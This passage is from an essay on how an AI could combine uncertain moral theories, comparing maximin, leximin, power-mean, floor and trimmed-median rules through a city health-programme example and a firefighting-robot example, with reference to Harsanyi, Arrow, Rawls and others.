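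Using the status quo also has a perverse effect, because the worse the present programme scores on a theory, the less influence that theory has over what replaces it. If the present programme scored −40 on consent instead of 20, all three programmes would be large improvements by that theory's standard, and maximin would pick A. If instead the present programme scored 0 for total benefit and priority and 20 for consent, maximin would pick C. A city official who can change the present programme before the AI decides can therefore steer the decision.

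Other baselines are possible. Some AI designs assign zero to shutting the AI down, and bargaining theory assigns it to what each party gets if talks fail. The forum post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes a "random dictator", which picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and does whatever that theory ranks highest. Each theory's scores are then scaled so that this baseline gets 0 and the theory's best option gets 1.

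In the health example, the random dictator chooses A 99 per cent of the time and C the rest. This is so close to ideal on the total-benefit theory that the unit is only half a point, and B's score on that theory becomes −79. A's lowest score is −0.01, so maximin picks A. The credences therefore affect the choice through the scale, even though maximin itself ignores them.

Duplicating an existing option does not affect this scale, which is an advantage over using a random option as the baseline. But *Best utility normalisation method to date?* also points out that a probable theory benefits twice when the AI adds up the scores, from a larger scale and a larger weight. A commenter adds that if the parties can choose which action to submit to the random dictator, one might submit an action that is worse for itself in order to spoil the others' scales.

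### From 0 to 1

If each theory's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, any option that is worst on some theory has a lowest score of 0. Maximin therefore avoids such options if possible, which is why it picks B. It also chooses the same options as minimax regret, because an option's regret on each theory is 1 minus its score.

Someone can manipulate this scale by adding a dummy option. Suppose a person who favours A proposes a compulsory programme that scores 45 for total benefit, 40 for priority and −200 for consent. The programme has no chance of being chosen, but it widens the consent theory's range so much that A's score on that theory rises from 0 to 0.91. The lowest scores are now 0.91 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, so maximin picks A. The scale has another problem when there are only two options, because each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other,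 so maximin ties whenever two theories disagree.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term "narrow" for methods that rescale within each decision. They show that every narrow method in the family they study can lead an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness to choose A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. They prefer a broad version, which uses all the sets of options that the agent might face, weighted by how likely each set was before the agent learned anything. The broad version also allows a decision to matter more according to one theory than another. It is harder to use, because the agent has to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options.

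Even the broad version distorts some theories. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine Sophie, who has credence 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. On the 0-to-1 scale, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so she should not lie if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. She should not lie under maximin either, whatever her credence in each theory, because lying scores 0 on the absolutist theory, while telling the truth scores 1 there and loses less than a billionth of the scale on the utilitarian theory.

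### Equal variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favour equal variance, on the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision. A theory that rates every option the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance, but another natural measure of distance gives the 0-to-1 scale. They also derive equal variance from the requirement that a tiny increase in the agent's credence in a theory should raise the decision's expected score on that theory by the same amount, whichever theory it is.

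Both arguments concern influence on a sum, and they don't carry over to a minimum. The option with the highest sum depends only on the differences within each theory's scores, so the method doesn't need to adjust the theories' means. Maximin's choice also depends on the means, and it picks B if they are all zero and C if they stay at 60, 48.3 and 24. A designer who uses this method for maximin has to add a comparison of levels across theories, which neither argument supports.

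When scores are scaled to equal variance and added, a "spiky" function can control the sum. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post about AIs that aggregate the wishes of billions of people, gives the example of Bob, who gives one option the highest score and every other option the lowest. With N options, Bob's favourite scores √(N − 1) and everything else scores −1/√(N − 1). Most people have many nearly ideal options and many nearly terrible ones, so their scores stay moderate. If each of eight billion people would lose at most four points from Bob's favourite, Bob outvotes them all once there are about 10²¹ options. A powerful AI choosing how to reorganise the world would have far more options than that.

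Under maximin, Bob has almost no influence, because his lowest score is barely below zero and someone else nearly always has a lower one. Influence goes instead to someone with the opposite preferences, who hates one option and is indifferent between the rest. That person's score for the hated option is −√(N − 1), which amounts to a veto. Hating more options weakens the veto, and someone who hates half of them equally gives each hated option a score of only −1. People can therefore manipulate the rule by claiming to hate only the option most likely to beat their favourite.

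According to the forum post, Bob's problem arises only between people, partly because someone weighing moral theories considers few actions. With three health programmes, a spike reaches only 1.41. But an AI might score moral theories across as many options as it scores people's wishes. A theory on which only the best act is right and all others are equally wrong has the same shape as Bob's preferences, so it seems too optimistic to assume the problem is limited to people.

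### Reward functions with no natural size

Learned reward functions also have a scale problem, because behaviour reveals little about how large the rewards are. A cautious agent therefore has to bound its set of candidate reward functions, as an example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows. In the example, an agent watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. One reward function that fits the expert's behaviour gives a reward of k for the expert's action, so the agent's regret grows with k if there is any chance that it does something else. Another gives no reward for any action in the starting state and k everywhere else, so regret in the new environment grows with k if the agent always copies the expert. Both functions fit the demonstrations however large k is, so worst-case regret is infinite whatever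 the agent does.

Regret doesn't depend on where each reward function's zero lies, but it does depend on the units. The usual remedy is to restrict the reward for every action in every state to the range from −1 to 1. This makes the worst case finite, but according to the paper, nobody knows what bias this range introduces compared with some other bounded set. The paper also shows that the range is not neutral when an agent averages over rewards. In a small environment with four deterministic policies, a uniform distribution over the range makes one of them optimal with a probability of about one in six, rather than the neutral one in four, when the agent gives future rewards nearly full weight.

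### Rankings, prohibitions and imprecise scores

Some theories have no numbers to rescale. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which don't score options or rank them by how well they comply. A designer could score forbidden acts 0 and permitted acts 1, but how much the prohibition counted would depend on the scale used for the other theories.

A designer could instead score a forbidden act at minus infinity. Maximin can handle this because it only compares each option's lowest score. It rejects every forbidden act as long as some option breaks no prohibition. If every option breaks one, they all tie at minus infinity and maximin can't rank them. Expected choiceworthiness is undefined for an act that is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another.

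Theories that only rank the options also suit maximin better in principle, because level comparisons need no numbers, only a single ranking of every option as rated by every theory. But a ranking within one theory does not show whether an option rated by that theory belongs above or below one rated by another. Scoring options by rank, with 3 for the best programme and 1 for the worst, would make B the maximin choice, but it treats every step in the ranking as equal.

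Carr doubts that a credible moral theory could do no more than rank options. A ranking of giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school can't show that the gap between the last two is larger than the gap between the first two. Carr thinks it more plausible that some theories are imprecise, and represents each of these with a set of scoring functions instead of a single one. The same method works for precise theories whose scales can be compared only roughly.

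Suppose the AI knows only that one point on the consent theory is worth between 1 and 200 points on the others. A has the highest expected choiceworthiness if a consent point is worth less than about 140, and B does if it is worth more. C would have the highest only if a consent point were worth more than about 590. V-admissibility, a rule that Carr discusses, permits an option if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness on at least one of the possible scales, so it permits A and B but not C.

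A more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected choiceworthiness across the possible scales is highest. It resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a set of scales in place of a set of probabilities, and unlike maximin over theories it still uses the AI's credences. But its choice again depends on where the zero lies. Suppose a consent point may be worth up to 300 of the other points. Γ-maximin then picks B if rescaling the consent scores keeps the status quo score of 20 fixed, but A if it keeps zero fixed. V-admissibility is safer here because it never compares a score on one scale with a score on another.

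When several theories are imprecise, the AI must also decide how to pair one theory's scoring functions with another's. Carr gives an example with two equally likely theories, each with two possible scoring functions. Under one pairing, option A's expected score is either 4.5 or 0 and option B's is either 1 or 2, so V-admissibility permits both. Under the other pairing, A's expected score is either 2.5 or 2 and B's is always 1.5, so V-admissibility permits only A. Nothing about morality seems to settle which pairing is correct.

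Carr's preferred solution avoids comparing complete theories. Instead, the agent is uncertain how choiceworthy each act is, and the possibilities are defined relative to one another. An act may be acceptable but unremarkable, wrong but not evil, or monstrous. Makins bases a single scale on the agent's own desires. For each theory, the agent considers how much it would want an option if that theory were true. But an AI's desires depend on how its designers build and train it, so they would still have to solve most of the problem.

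Carr's approach suits maximin better, because it describes levels directly. The AI could consider how bad each programme might be and choose the one whose worst possibility is least bad. The answer would still depend on which possibilities the AI takes seriously. Almost any act might be monstrous, and if the AI allows for that in all three health programmes, maximin can no longer choose between them.

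## Which gains and losses does maximin fail to count?

Suppose the city has put the three theories on one scale and everyone accepts the numbers. Programme A scores 90 for total benefit, 60 for priority to the worst off and 10 for consent. B scores 50, 50 and 30, and C scores 40, 35 and 32. Maximin still uses only each programme's lowest score. Welfare economists, who studied the rule as applied to people rather than theories, objected that it ignores gains that leave no one worse off, and that it lets a tiny gain at the bottom outweigh any loss higher up.

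### Gains that cost nothing

If A's total-benefit score rises from 90 to 1,000, its expected choiceworthiness rises from 77.5 to 623.5. Its place in the maximin ranking stays the same, because its lowest score is still 10. Critics often call this non-monotonicity, which is slightly misleading. Raising one of an option's scores never makes maximin rank the option lower. It just makes no difference unless it raises the option's lowest score. (Bargaining theorists use "monotonicity" for a different condition, due to Ehud Kalai, about enlarging the set of outcomes that the parties can reach.)

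Maximin violates strong Pareto, the principle that an option better on at least one theory and worse on none is better overall. Suppose a new programme, E, scores 80, 70 and 32. It scores twice as high as C on two theories and the same on the third, yet maximin ranks them equally. Maximin satisfies only weak Pareto, the principle that an option with a higher score on every theory is better.

A single theory can create such ties between all the programmes. Suppose the AI adds a pessimistic theory that scores every programme 5. That theory gives no reason to prefer any programme, but every programme's lowest score is now 5, so maximin ranks them all equally.

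The standard repair is leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin. Write a₍₁₎ for option a's lowest score, a₍₂₎ for its second-lowest, and so on up to its highest. Leximin ranks a above b if

$$a_{(k)} > b_{(k)} \text{ for some } k, \text{ and } a_{(i)} = b_{(i)} \text{ for every } i < k$$

All the programmes tie at 5 on the pessimistic theory, so that theory no longer affects the choice and leximin compares the scores above it. E and C tie again at 32, and E wins because its next score is 70 and C's is 35. Leximin also helps when every option breaks some absolute prohibition and so scores minus infinity on at least one theory. It then ranks highest the options that the fewest theories forbid.

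Breaking ties this way is not always safe. In the example of the two trains, the AI's learned function scores the three safe switch settings correctly but gives the crash 1 instead of 0. Suppose the candidates are this function and four variants, each of which changes one of the four scores to 0. The variant that changes the crash's score is the true function. Every setting now has a worst score of 0, so maximin again ranks them equally, and an AI that picked at random would crash the trains a quarter of the time. An AI using leximin would compare the next-lowest scores, which are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 1, and choose the crash.

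### Which axioms lead to leximin?

Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) restates them as strong Pareto, anonymity (swapping scores between theories makes no difference) and Hammond equity. Hammond equity applies when two options differ on only two theories, and one of those theories gives both options a lower score than the other theory does. The option that scores higher on the lower-scoring theory must then be judged at least as good, however small its advantage on that theory and however large its disadvantage on the other.

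Hammond equity compares only two theories at a time, but applying it repeatedly can commit the AI to accepting losses on two theories for a smaller gain on a third. B scores 50 on total benefit, 50 on priority and 30 on consent. If the consent score rises to 31 and the priority score falls to 34, Hammond equity implies that the result is at least as good as B. If the consent score then rises to 31.5 and the total-benefit score falls to 39, Hammond equity implies that the new scores of 39, 34 and 31.5 are at least as good as the previous ones, and so at least as good as B's. C's scores of 40, 35 and 32 are higher on every theory, so C is better than B. In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) proves a general result of this kind. Under mild conditions, a rule that favours the worse off whenever only two people's interests are at stake must follow leximin in every case.

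Someone who cares about equality need not accept Hammond equity. Bosmans and Ooghe compare four people at levels 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 with the same people at 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000. Hammond equity ranks the second distribution higher, although it is more unequal by the Gini index and several other standard measures. Bosmans and Ooghe also consider a weaker condition, which applies only when one person is worst off and everyone else is at the same level. In that case, helping the worst-off person at the others' expense always reduces inequality. But even this weaker condition leads to maximin when combined with anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity.

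D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin by allowing only comparisons of levels, rather than by assuming Hammond equity. Suppose two theories favour different options, and one of them gives the lower score under both. An AI that can compare only levels cannot distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 50, so it must resolve all such conflicts the same way, always for the lower theory or always for the higher one. Excluding the rule that always favours the higher one leaves leximin.

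This derivation is weaker support for leximin than it looks. Adding up the scores satisfies all of d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions except the one about information, which they stress is the only difference between the two rules. An AI that can compare only levels has a reason to use leximin, but one that knows consent would gain 2 points and priority would lose 15 ignores that knowledge if it uses leximin.

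Leximin also violates continuity. If E's consent score is below 32, however slightly, leximin ranks C above E, but at exactly 32 it ranks E above C. Under maximin, the same change only turns a narrow loss into a tie. Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only continuous rule that satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto and Hammond equity. Since maximin violates strong Pareto, anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity must choose between strong Pareto and continuity.

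This matters in practice because an AI's scores are estimates, and a consent score can't be trusted to the third decimal place. Exact ties are rare among estimated scores, apart from special cases such as the pessimistic theory, so leximin usually chooses the same option as maximin. No continuous objective function can represent leximin, so a designer who trains a system by small adjustments to such a function also has to settle for an approximation.

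### Small gains and large losses

Leximin also ranks C above B, although C scores 2 points higher on consent, 10 points lower on total benefit and 15 points lower on priority. It would rank C higher however large those two losses were, even if B scored a million on both total benefit and priority.

Arrow (1973) objects in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that, when maximin is applied to people, any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to someone better off, provided that the loss does not make the better-off person the worse off of the two. He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

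Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that under maximin the drug goes to the second patient, who is less fortunate, while by common sense it should go to the first.

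Harsanyi's conclusion depends on what the scores measure. It follows if they cover whole lives and the cancer patient's life has gone worse overall. If they measure how much longer each patient lives, someone scores close to zero whichever patient gets the drug. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, and leximin favours treating the patient who would recover.

Another of Harsanyi's examples avoids this problem. A society of two people has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left over, which it can't divide. It could teach higher mathematics to one of them, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject. Or it could train the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie their shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training. Harsanyi then makes the society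 large and the disabled person's treatment very expensive, so that paying for it means denying higher education to some of the most gifted people. Maximin still requires the treatment, however many people lose their education and however much they wanted it.

One of Rawls's replies was that maximin is meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples do not depend on scale. A country must decide whether to give priority in medical care to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that choice can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. Rawls's restriction is even harder to apply to a general-purpose AI, since the same system might both allocate one hospital bed and draft a national budget.

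Rawls also expected the conflict to be rare, because in a "close-knit" society raising the prospects of the better off continually improves those of the worst off. Arrow thought this plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. If it were true, he added, maximin and adding up utilities would recommend the same policies. There is even less reason to expect moral theories to be close-knit. In the health example, moving from C to A raises the total-benefit score by 50 but lowers the consent score by 22.

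Some of the criticism targets a stricter rule than Rawls proposed. In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, not just to the worst-off person. Under that rule, one patient with an expensive condition would have less control over policy. But Tungodden and Vallentyne find that several plausible definitions of the group produce a rule close to leximin if the ranking must contain no cycles.

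Another of Arrow's examples fits moral theories especially well. The worst-off person in society may be someone who can enjoy very little because of illness or temperament. Maximin then distributes income according to how that person fares, even though extra income does them little good. The consent theory is in the same position among the three theories. Its scores for the programmes range only from 10 to 32, so the choice of programme makes less difference on that theory than on either of the others, yet its scores determine which programme maximin chooses.

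### Why is a compromise hard to find?

We might want a rule that protects the worst off without always putting them first. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station in which a man is trapped and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On this view, a large gain for one badly off person can outweigh any number of small losses. Most people would also say that a trivial gain for one person cannot outweigh large losses for everyone else.

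Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that anyone who accepts two claims has to accept maximin. The first is that tiny gains to many well-off people cannot justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. The second is replication invariance, the requirement that a ranking must not change if we replace every person with the same number of identical copies.

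*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) gives a version of the proof whose main steps are easy to follow with numbers. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 90, and that a gain of 10 for one badly off person outweighs a loss of 1 for every well-off person, however many there are. Now suppose there are a thousand people at each level.

1. Give one of the thousand badly off people 10 points, at a cost of 1 point to each of the thousand well-off people. By assumption, this is no worse.
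2. Share those 10 points equally among the badly off, so that each gains 0.01. This reduces inequality and leaves the total unchanged, so it is no worse either.
3. Repeat both steps forty times. Each badly off person has now gained 0.4 and each well-off person has lost 40.
4. Undo the copying. One person's gain of 0.4 now outweighs another person's loss of 40.

With a hundred thousand copies, a gain of 0.004 would be enough. A modest protection for the worst off has turned into absolute priority.

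Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe a rule that escapes by violating replication invariance. It gives the highest score a weight of 1, the next 2, then 4, and so on. The lowest score always weighs more than all the others together, but its weight is finite, so copying every score can reverse the ranking. The rule puts (3, 10) ahead of (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but puts (5, 5, 5, 5) ahead of (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance highly plausible and would rather look for a weakness elsewhere.

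Sakamoto shows that no rule can both protect the worst off in Scanlon's way and let large gains for some fixed number of people outweigh a small loss for one, even if the rule violates replication invariance. A rule can do both if the demand for aggregation instead requires the large gains to go to a fixed proportion of the population, but only by violating replication invariance.

This way out is particularly unattractive for moral theories. Copying every theory the same number of times is like a philosopher splitting each one into the same number of versions, all of which agree about every programme. It would be strange if that split changed which programme the city should choose.

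### Rules between the average and the minimum

Many intermediate rules give up Scanlon's judgement instead. They apply a concave function to each score before adding, so that an extra point counts for more when the score is low. In ethics this approach is known as prioritarianism. Arrow describes a family of such sums that has maximin as its limit. With n theories and all scores positive, it is

$$W_r(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in T} t(a)^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

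Arrow omits the division by n, which doesn't affect the ranking. At r = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As r approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which ranks options by the product of their scores. As r falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Arrow presents the exponent as a measure of risk aversion, so an extremely risk-averse person who might turn out to be any member of society would nearly follow maximin.

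The table compares these rules with a few others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (r = 1) | 53.3 | 43.3 | 35.7 | A |
| r = 0.5 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 35.6 | A |
| Geometric mean (r near 0) | 37.8 | 42.2 | 35.5 | B |
| r = −1 | 23.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | B |
| r = −10 | 11.2 | 33.4 | 34.3 | C |
| Lowest score | 10 | 30 | 32 | C |
| Average of the two lowest scores | 35 | 40 | 33.5 | B |
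| Weights of 4, 2 and 1, largest on the lowest score | 250 | 270 | 238 | B |
| Floor of 20, then expected choiceworthiness | Excluded | 49.8 | 38.0 | B |

Most of the compromises choose B, which maximin rejects because C's worst case is 2 points better. As r falls, A ranks first until about 0.27, then B ranks first until about −7.5, and C ranks first only below that.

An AI that has credences in the theories can use them as weights instead of the equal weights 1/n. B then overtakes A at about r = −2.6, and C overtakes B only at about r = −25, because the consent theory has a credence of 0.01. Splitting a theory into several versions also no longer changes the result, because the versions share the original theory's credence.

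Fleurbaey and colleagues object that these sums still let trivial benefits to enough well-off people outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person, which is what Scanlon wanted to rule out. This is less of a worry for theories with credences, because the credences add up to 1 however many theories there are.

The harder problem is that the power sums need a meaningful zero. If every score rises by 100, the geometric mean switches from B to A, while the plain average and maximin keep their choices. If the status quo is zero, A's consent score is −10 and the formula breaks down. With the "effective reward" of Hahami and colleagues, adding 100 to every score doesn't change the choice, but doubling every score can. D'Aspremont and Gevers asked which rules would remain if the AI could compare both levels and units. Deschamps and Gevers answered in 1978 that, given the other conditions,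 only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ would qualify. A smooth compromise of this kind therefore needs a further fact about the scale, and such facts are scarce for moral theories.

Weights can also depend on rank, as in the doubling rule. Buchak's *Relative Priority* defends a view of this type for people, in which benefits to those who are worse off than others matter more because of that relative position, whatever their absolute level. Such rules don't need a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to every score changes neither the ranks nor the differences between scores.

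A floor rule handles protection and aggregation in separate steps. The AI first discards every option that scores below the floor on at least one theory, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. It picks A if the floor is 10 or less, B if it is above 10 and up to 30, and C if it is above 30 and up to 32. No programme meets a higher floor, so the AI also needs a fallback. Some methods for training language models use floors, and Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, include a guaranteed minimum among the aims that a planner could build into a learning system. They also observe that even an unweighted average is a judgement about how to distribute value, so designers who simply average are still making that judgement.

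Above the floor, every gain counts. E beats C, as strong Pareto requires, and A's rise from 90 to 1,000 would count too if A met the floor. Arrow's objection still applies, but only at the threshold. With a floor of 30, lowering B's consent score to 29.9 would exclude B and leave the city with C. One advantage of a floor is that it can differ between theories. A designer could exclude whatever each theory counts as a serious wrong by its own standard, which requires no comparison of levels between theories. The averaging would still require comparing units between them.

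### Do theories have claims?

A defender of maximin over theories can reply that Harsanyi's and Arrow's examples don't apply, because they are about people. The gifted student who loses a university place has a complaint, but nobody has one merely because the total-benefit score falls from 50 to 40, so the AI hasn't ignored any victims' losses.

I think this reply does maximin more harm than good.

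If theories have no claims, the consent theory has no claim to its 2 points either, and the case for giving them priority fails. The AI is then a single agent facing a risk. By its own credences, C has a 0.99 probability of being worse than B by at least 10 points and a 0.01 probability of being better by 2 points. If the consent theory is true, B wrongs some people slightly more than C does, but the consent scores already include that wrong, so giving the theory a claim of its own would count the wrong twice.

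Rawls objected that utilitarianism merges everyone's desires into a single system, as if society were one person. Arrow replied that any theory of justice has to combine people's satisfactions somehow. Even if Rawls is right about society, his objection doesn't apply to an agent weighing its own uncertainty, because all the credences belong to that one agent.

The violation of strong Pareto is also harder to excuse when the scores belong to moral theories than when they belong to people. If they belonged to people, a strict egalitarian might be unmoved by E's advantages over C, since they widen the gap between the top and the bottom. But a gap between the scores of two theories is not an inequality between people. E is better than C on two theories and equal to it on the third, the consent theory, so an AI could be right to choose C only on the consent theory.

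An AI that is unsure which theory is right can also escape Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma by letting enough small gains outweigh a large loss. Scanlon refused to allow this because Jones is a person in pain, a reason that doesn't apply to theories. Caution may still justify a concave sum or a floor, but maximin would require unlimited risk aversion.

If the three columns stand for groups of residents, the dilemma is real, because the people at the bottom have claims. But Scanlon's example gives option C little direct support. Jones escapes terrible pain while each viewer loses only a little, whereas moving from B to C gives 1 per cent of residents 2 points and takes at least 10 from everyone else. The city could protect that 1 per cent by setting a minimum of 30 points and choosing B.

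## Can a very improbable theory take control?

In the health example, the AI has a credence of only 0.01 in the consent theory, but including that theory changes maximin's choice from A to C. The choice would change even if the credence were one in a billion.

Harsanyi thought this was maximin's basic fault and illustrated it with a choice between two jobs. You live in New York, where one employer offers you tedious, badly paid work. Another offers you interesting, well-paid work in Chicago, but you would have to fly there the next day.

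| Job | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much you want the better job. Suppose death scores 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100. Maximising expected utility would then favour Chicago if the chance of a crash were below one in ten. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

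The problem is at least as bad with moral theories, because people have condemned such a wide range of acts. Some religious traditions forbid lending at interest, and one forbids blood transfusions. If a hospital's AI used maximin and its candidate theories included one that forbids transfusions, it would let a patient die if that theory scored a transfusion lower than any other theory scored letting the patient die.

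Rawls recommended maximin only for exceptional choices, such as choosing a society's basic principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues on his behalf that Harsanyi's examples show only that maximin is often irrational, not that it always is. It compares Rawls's choosers to people who buy insurance, which is sensible even for someone who enjoys taking risks. It also argues that people who would risk the right to practise their religion for a chance of greater wealth do not take their religion seriously.

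The comparison with insurance supports caution, but not maximin. People buy insurance when the premium is reasonable for the size and likelihood of the loss, and they would not give up half their income to insure against a one-in-a-billion accident. This fits better with Harsanyi's view that maximin gives reasonable advice only when the option it selects has an expected utility close to the highest available. In the health example, C has only about half of A's expected choiceworthiness.

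### The firefighting robot

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very little credence controls a decision. Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition and use it to compare maximin with three other rules. In their running example, a small robot is in a burning building, and firefighters need about five minutes to reach it. A person has collapsed in the room on the right, which will burn out before the firefighters arrive unless the robot controls the fire. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. The robot has time for only one room.

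The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which counts the expected number of lives saved. That number is two on the left and one on the right. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory, on which it has an absolute duty to save anyone it finds in immediate danger.

| Room | Utilitarian (0.99) | Deontological (0.01) | Lowest score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
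| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Both maximin and expected choiceworthiness send the robot to the right, even though it has almost all its credence in a theory that favours going left. Expected choiceworthiness would send it to the left if its credence in the deontological theory fell below about 1 in 9,000, but maximin would send it to the right at any credence above zero.

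Szabo and colleagues assume that the two theories share a meaningful scale, so a difference of 9,000 points on one is 9,000 times a difference of one point on the other. Expected choiceworthiness is then less obviously wrong, because a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that large might well deserve more weight than a 99 per cent chance of a small one. If the answer still seems wrong, the problem may be the scores rather than the rule. Szabo and colleagues reject simply rescaling the scores, because some real prohibitions carry extreme weight. They cite the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences.

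Their definition of fanaticism has two parts. A group of theories is a *dominant subset* if using only that group, with its credences scaled up to add to 1, gives the same ranking of the options as the full set, and using only the remaining theories gives a different ranking. In the example, the deontological theory is a dominant subset under both rules.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k-fanatical*, for a number k between 0 and 0.5, if it is always possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant subset, whatever the options and whatever theories the agent starts with. One dominant subset is not enough to make a rule fanatical. For example, if two theories with equal credence favour different rooms by the same margin, Szabo and colleagues find it entirely reasonable for a third theory with a credence of 0.01 to break the tie. A rule that is k-fanatical for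 every k in that range is *Pascalian*. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

Szabo and colleagues prove that maximin and expected choiceworthiness are both Pascalian. The health example shows how the proofs work. To make maximin abandon C, add a theory that scores A and B at 9 and C at 8. These are now the lowest scores in the table, so C drops from first place to last. (The published proof gives the lowest score to the option that maximin already ranks last, which may not change the ranking. Giving it to maximin's favourite, as here, fixes this.)

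Expected choiceworthiness is harder to control than maximin. A's expected score is 27.7 points higher than B's, so a new theory with a credence of one in a billion would have to score B almost 28 billion points above A to reverse their order. Under maximin, a difference of one point is enough if the scores are low enough. The definition does not capture this contrast because it covers only how little credence a controlling theory needs, not how large its stakes must be. If the size of scores were limited, a theory with a low enough credence could not control expected choiceworthiness, but it could still control maximin.

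### Why only pessimistic theories control maximin

A theory can determine maximin's choice only by giving low scores. Szabo and colleagues replace the robot's deontological theory with an optimistic one that scores the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. The lowest scores are now the utilitarian ones, −1 for left and −2 for right, so the robot goes left under maximin. Under expected choiceworthiness it still goes right, by 18.02 to 9.01. Maximin is therefore protected against theories that attach enormous rewards to an act, as Pascal's wager does, but not against theories that attach enormous penalties.

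A theory controls maximin here if its scores are lower than the other theories' scores, whatever their sign, although Szabo and colleagues suggest that the sign may matter. If we subtract 12,000 from both of the optimistic theory's scores, they become −11,000 and −10,000. The theory still favours the right room by 1,000 points, but it now controls maximin. Whether an improbable theory controls maximin therefore depends on comparing levels between theories, which is often the hardest kind of comparison to justify.

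### Ignoring the extreme scores

A few extreme values can distort an average, so statisticians sometimes leave them out. Szabo and colleagues adapt this to moral theories as the *k-trimmed mean*. For each option, the agent sorts the theories by the score they give it. It drops the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With k at 0.1, the robot drops the deontological theory for both rooms and goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical for any credence limit above k.

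Trimming as much as possible leaves the *weighted median*, the score with at most half the credence on theories that score the option lower and at most half on theories that score it higher. The robot also goes left under the median, and Szabo and colleagues prove that the median is not k-fanatical for any k below one half.

The median stops a very improbable theory from taking control by ignoring the size of the stakes. If one theory has a credence above 0.5, the median follows it. If the robot's credence in the deontological theory rises from 0.01 to 0.49, it still goes left, gaining one point on the utilitarian theory and losing 9,000 on the deontological one. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback, and expect the best solution to be a moderate amount of trimming.

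The theorem about the median also promises less than it seems to. To show that a rule is not fanatical, Szabo and colleagues need only one starting point from which no improbable group of theories can take control. Theirs is an agent with two options and a single theory. An agent that starts with two theories can still lose control to a third. Suppose its credences are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01:

| Option | First theory (0.495) | Second theory (0.495) | Third theory (0.01) | Weighted median | Weighted average |
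|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 49.7 |
| Y | 80 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 42.4 |

The first two theories share 99 per cent of the credence and both favour X, but the median picks Y because the third theory's scores happen to lie in the middle. A theory with 1 per cent of the credence therefore determines the choice.

### A minimum credence

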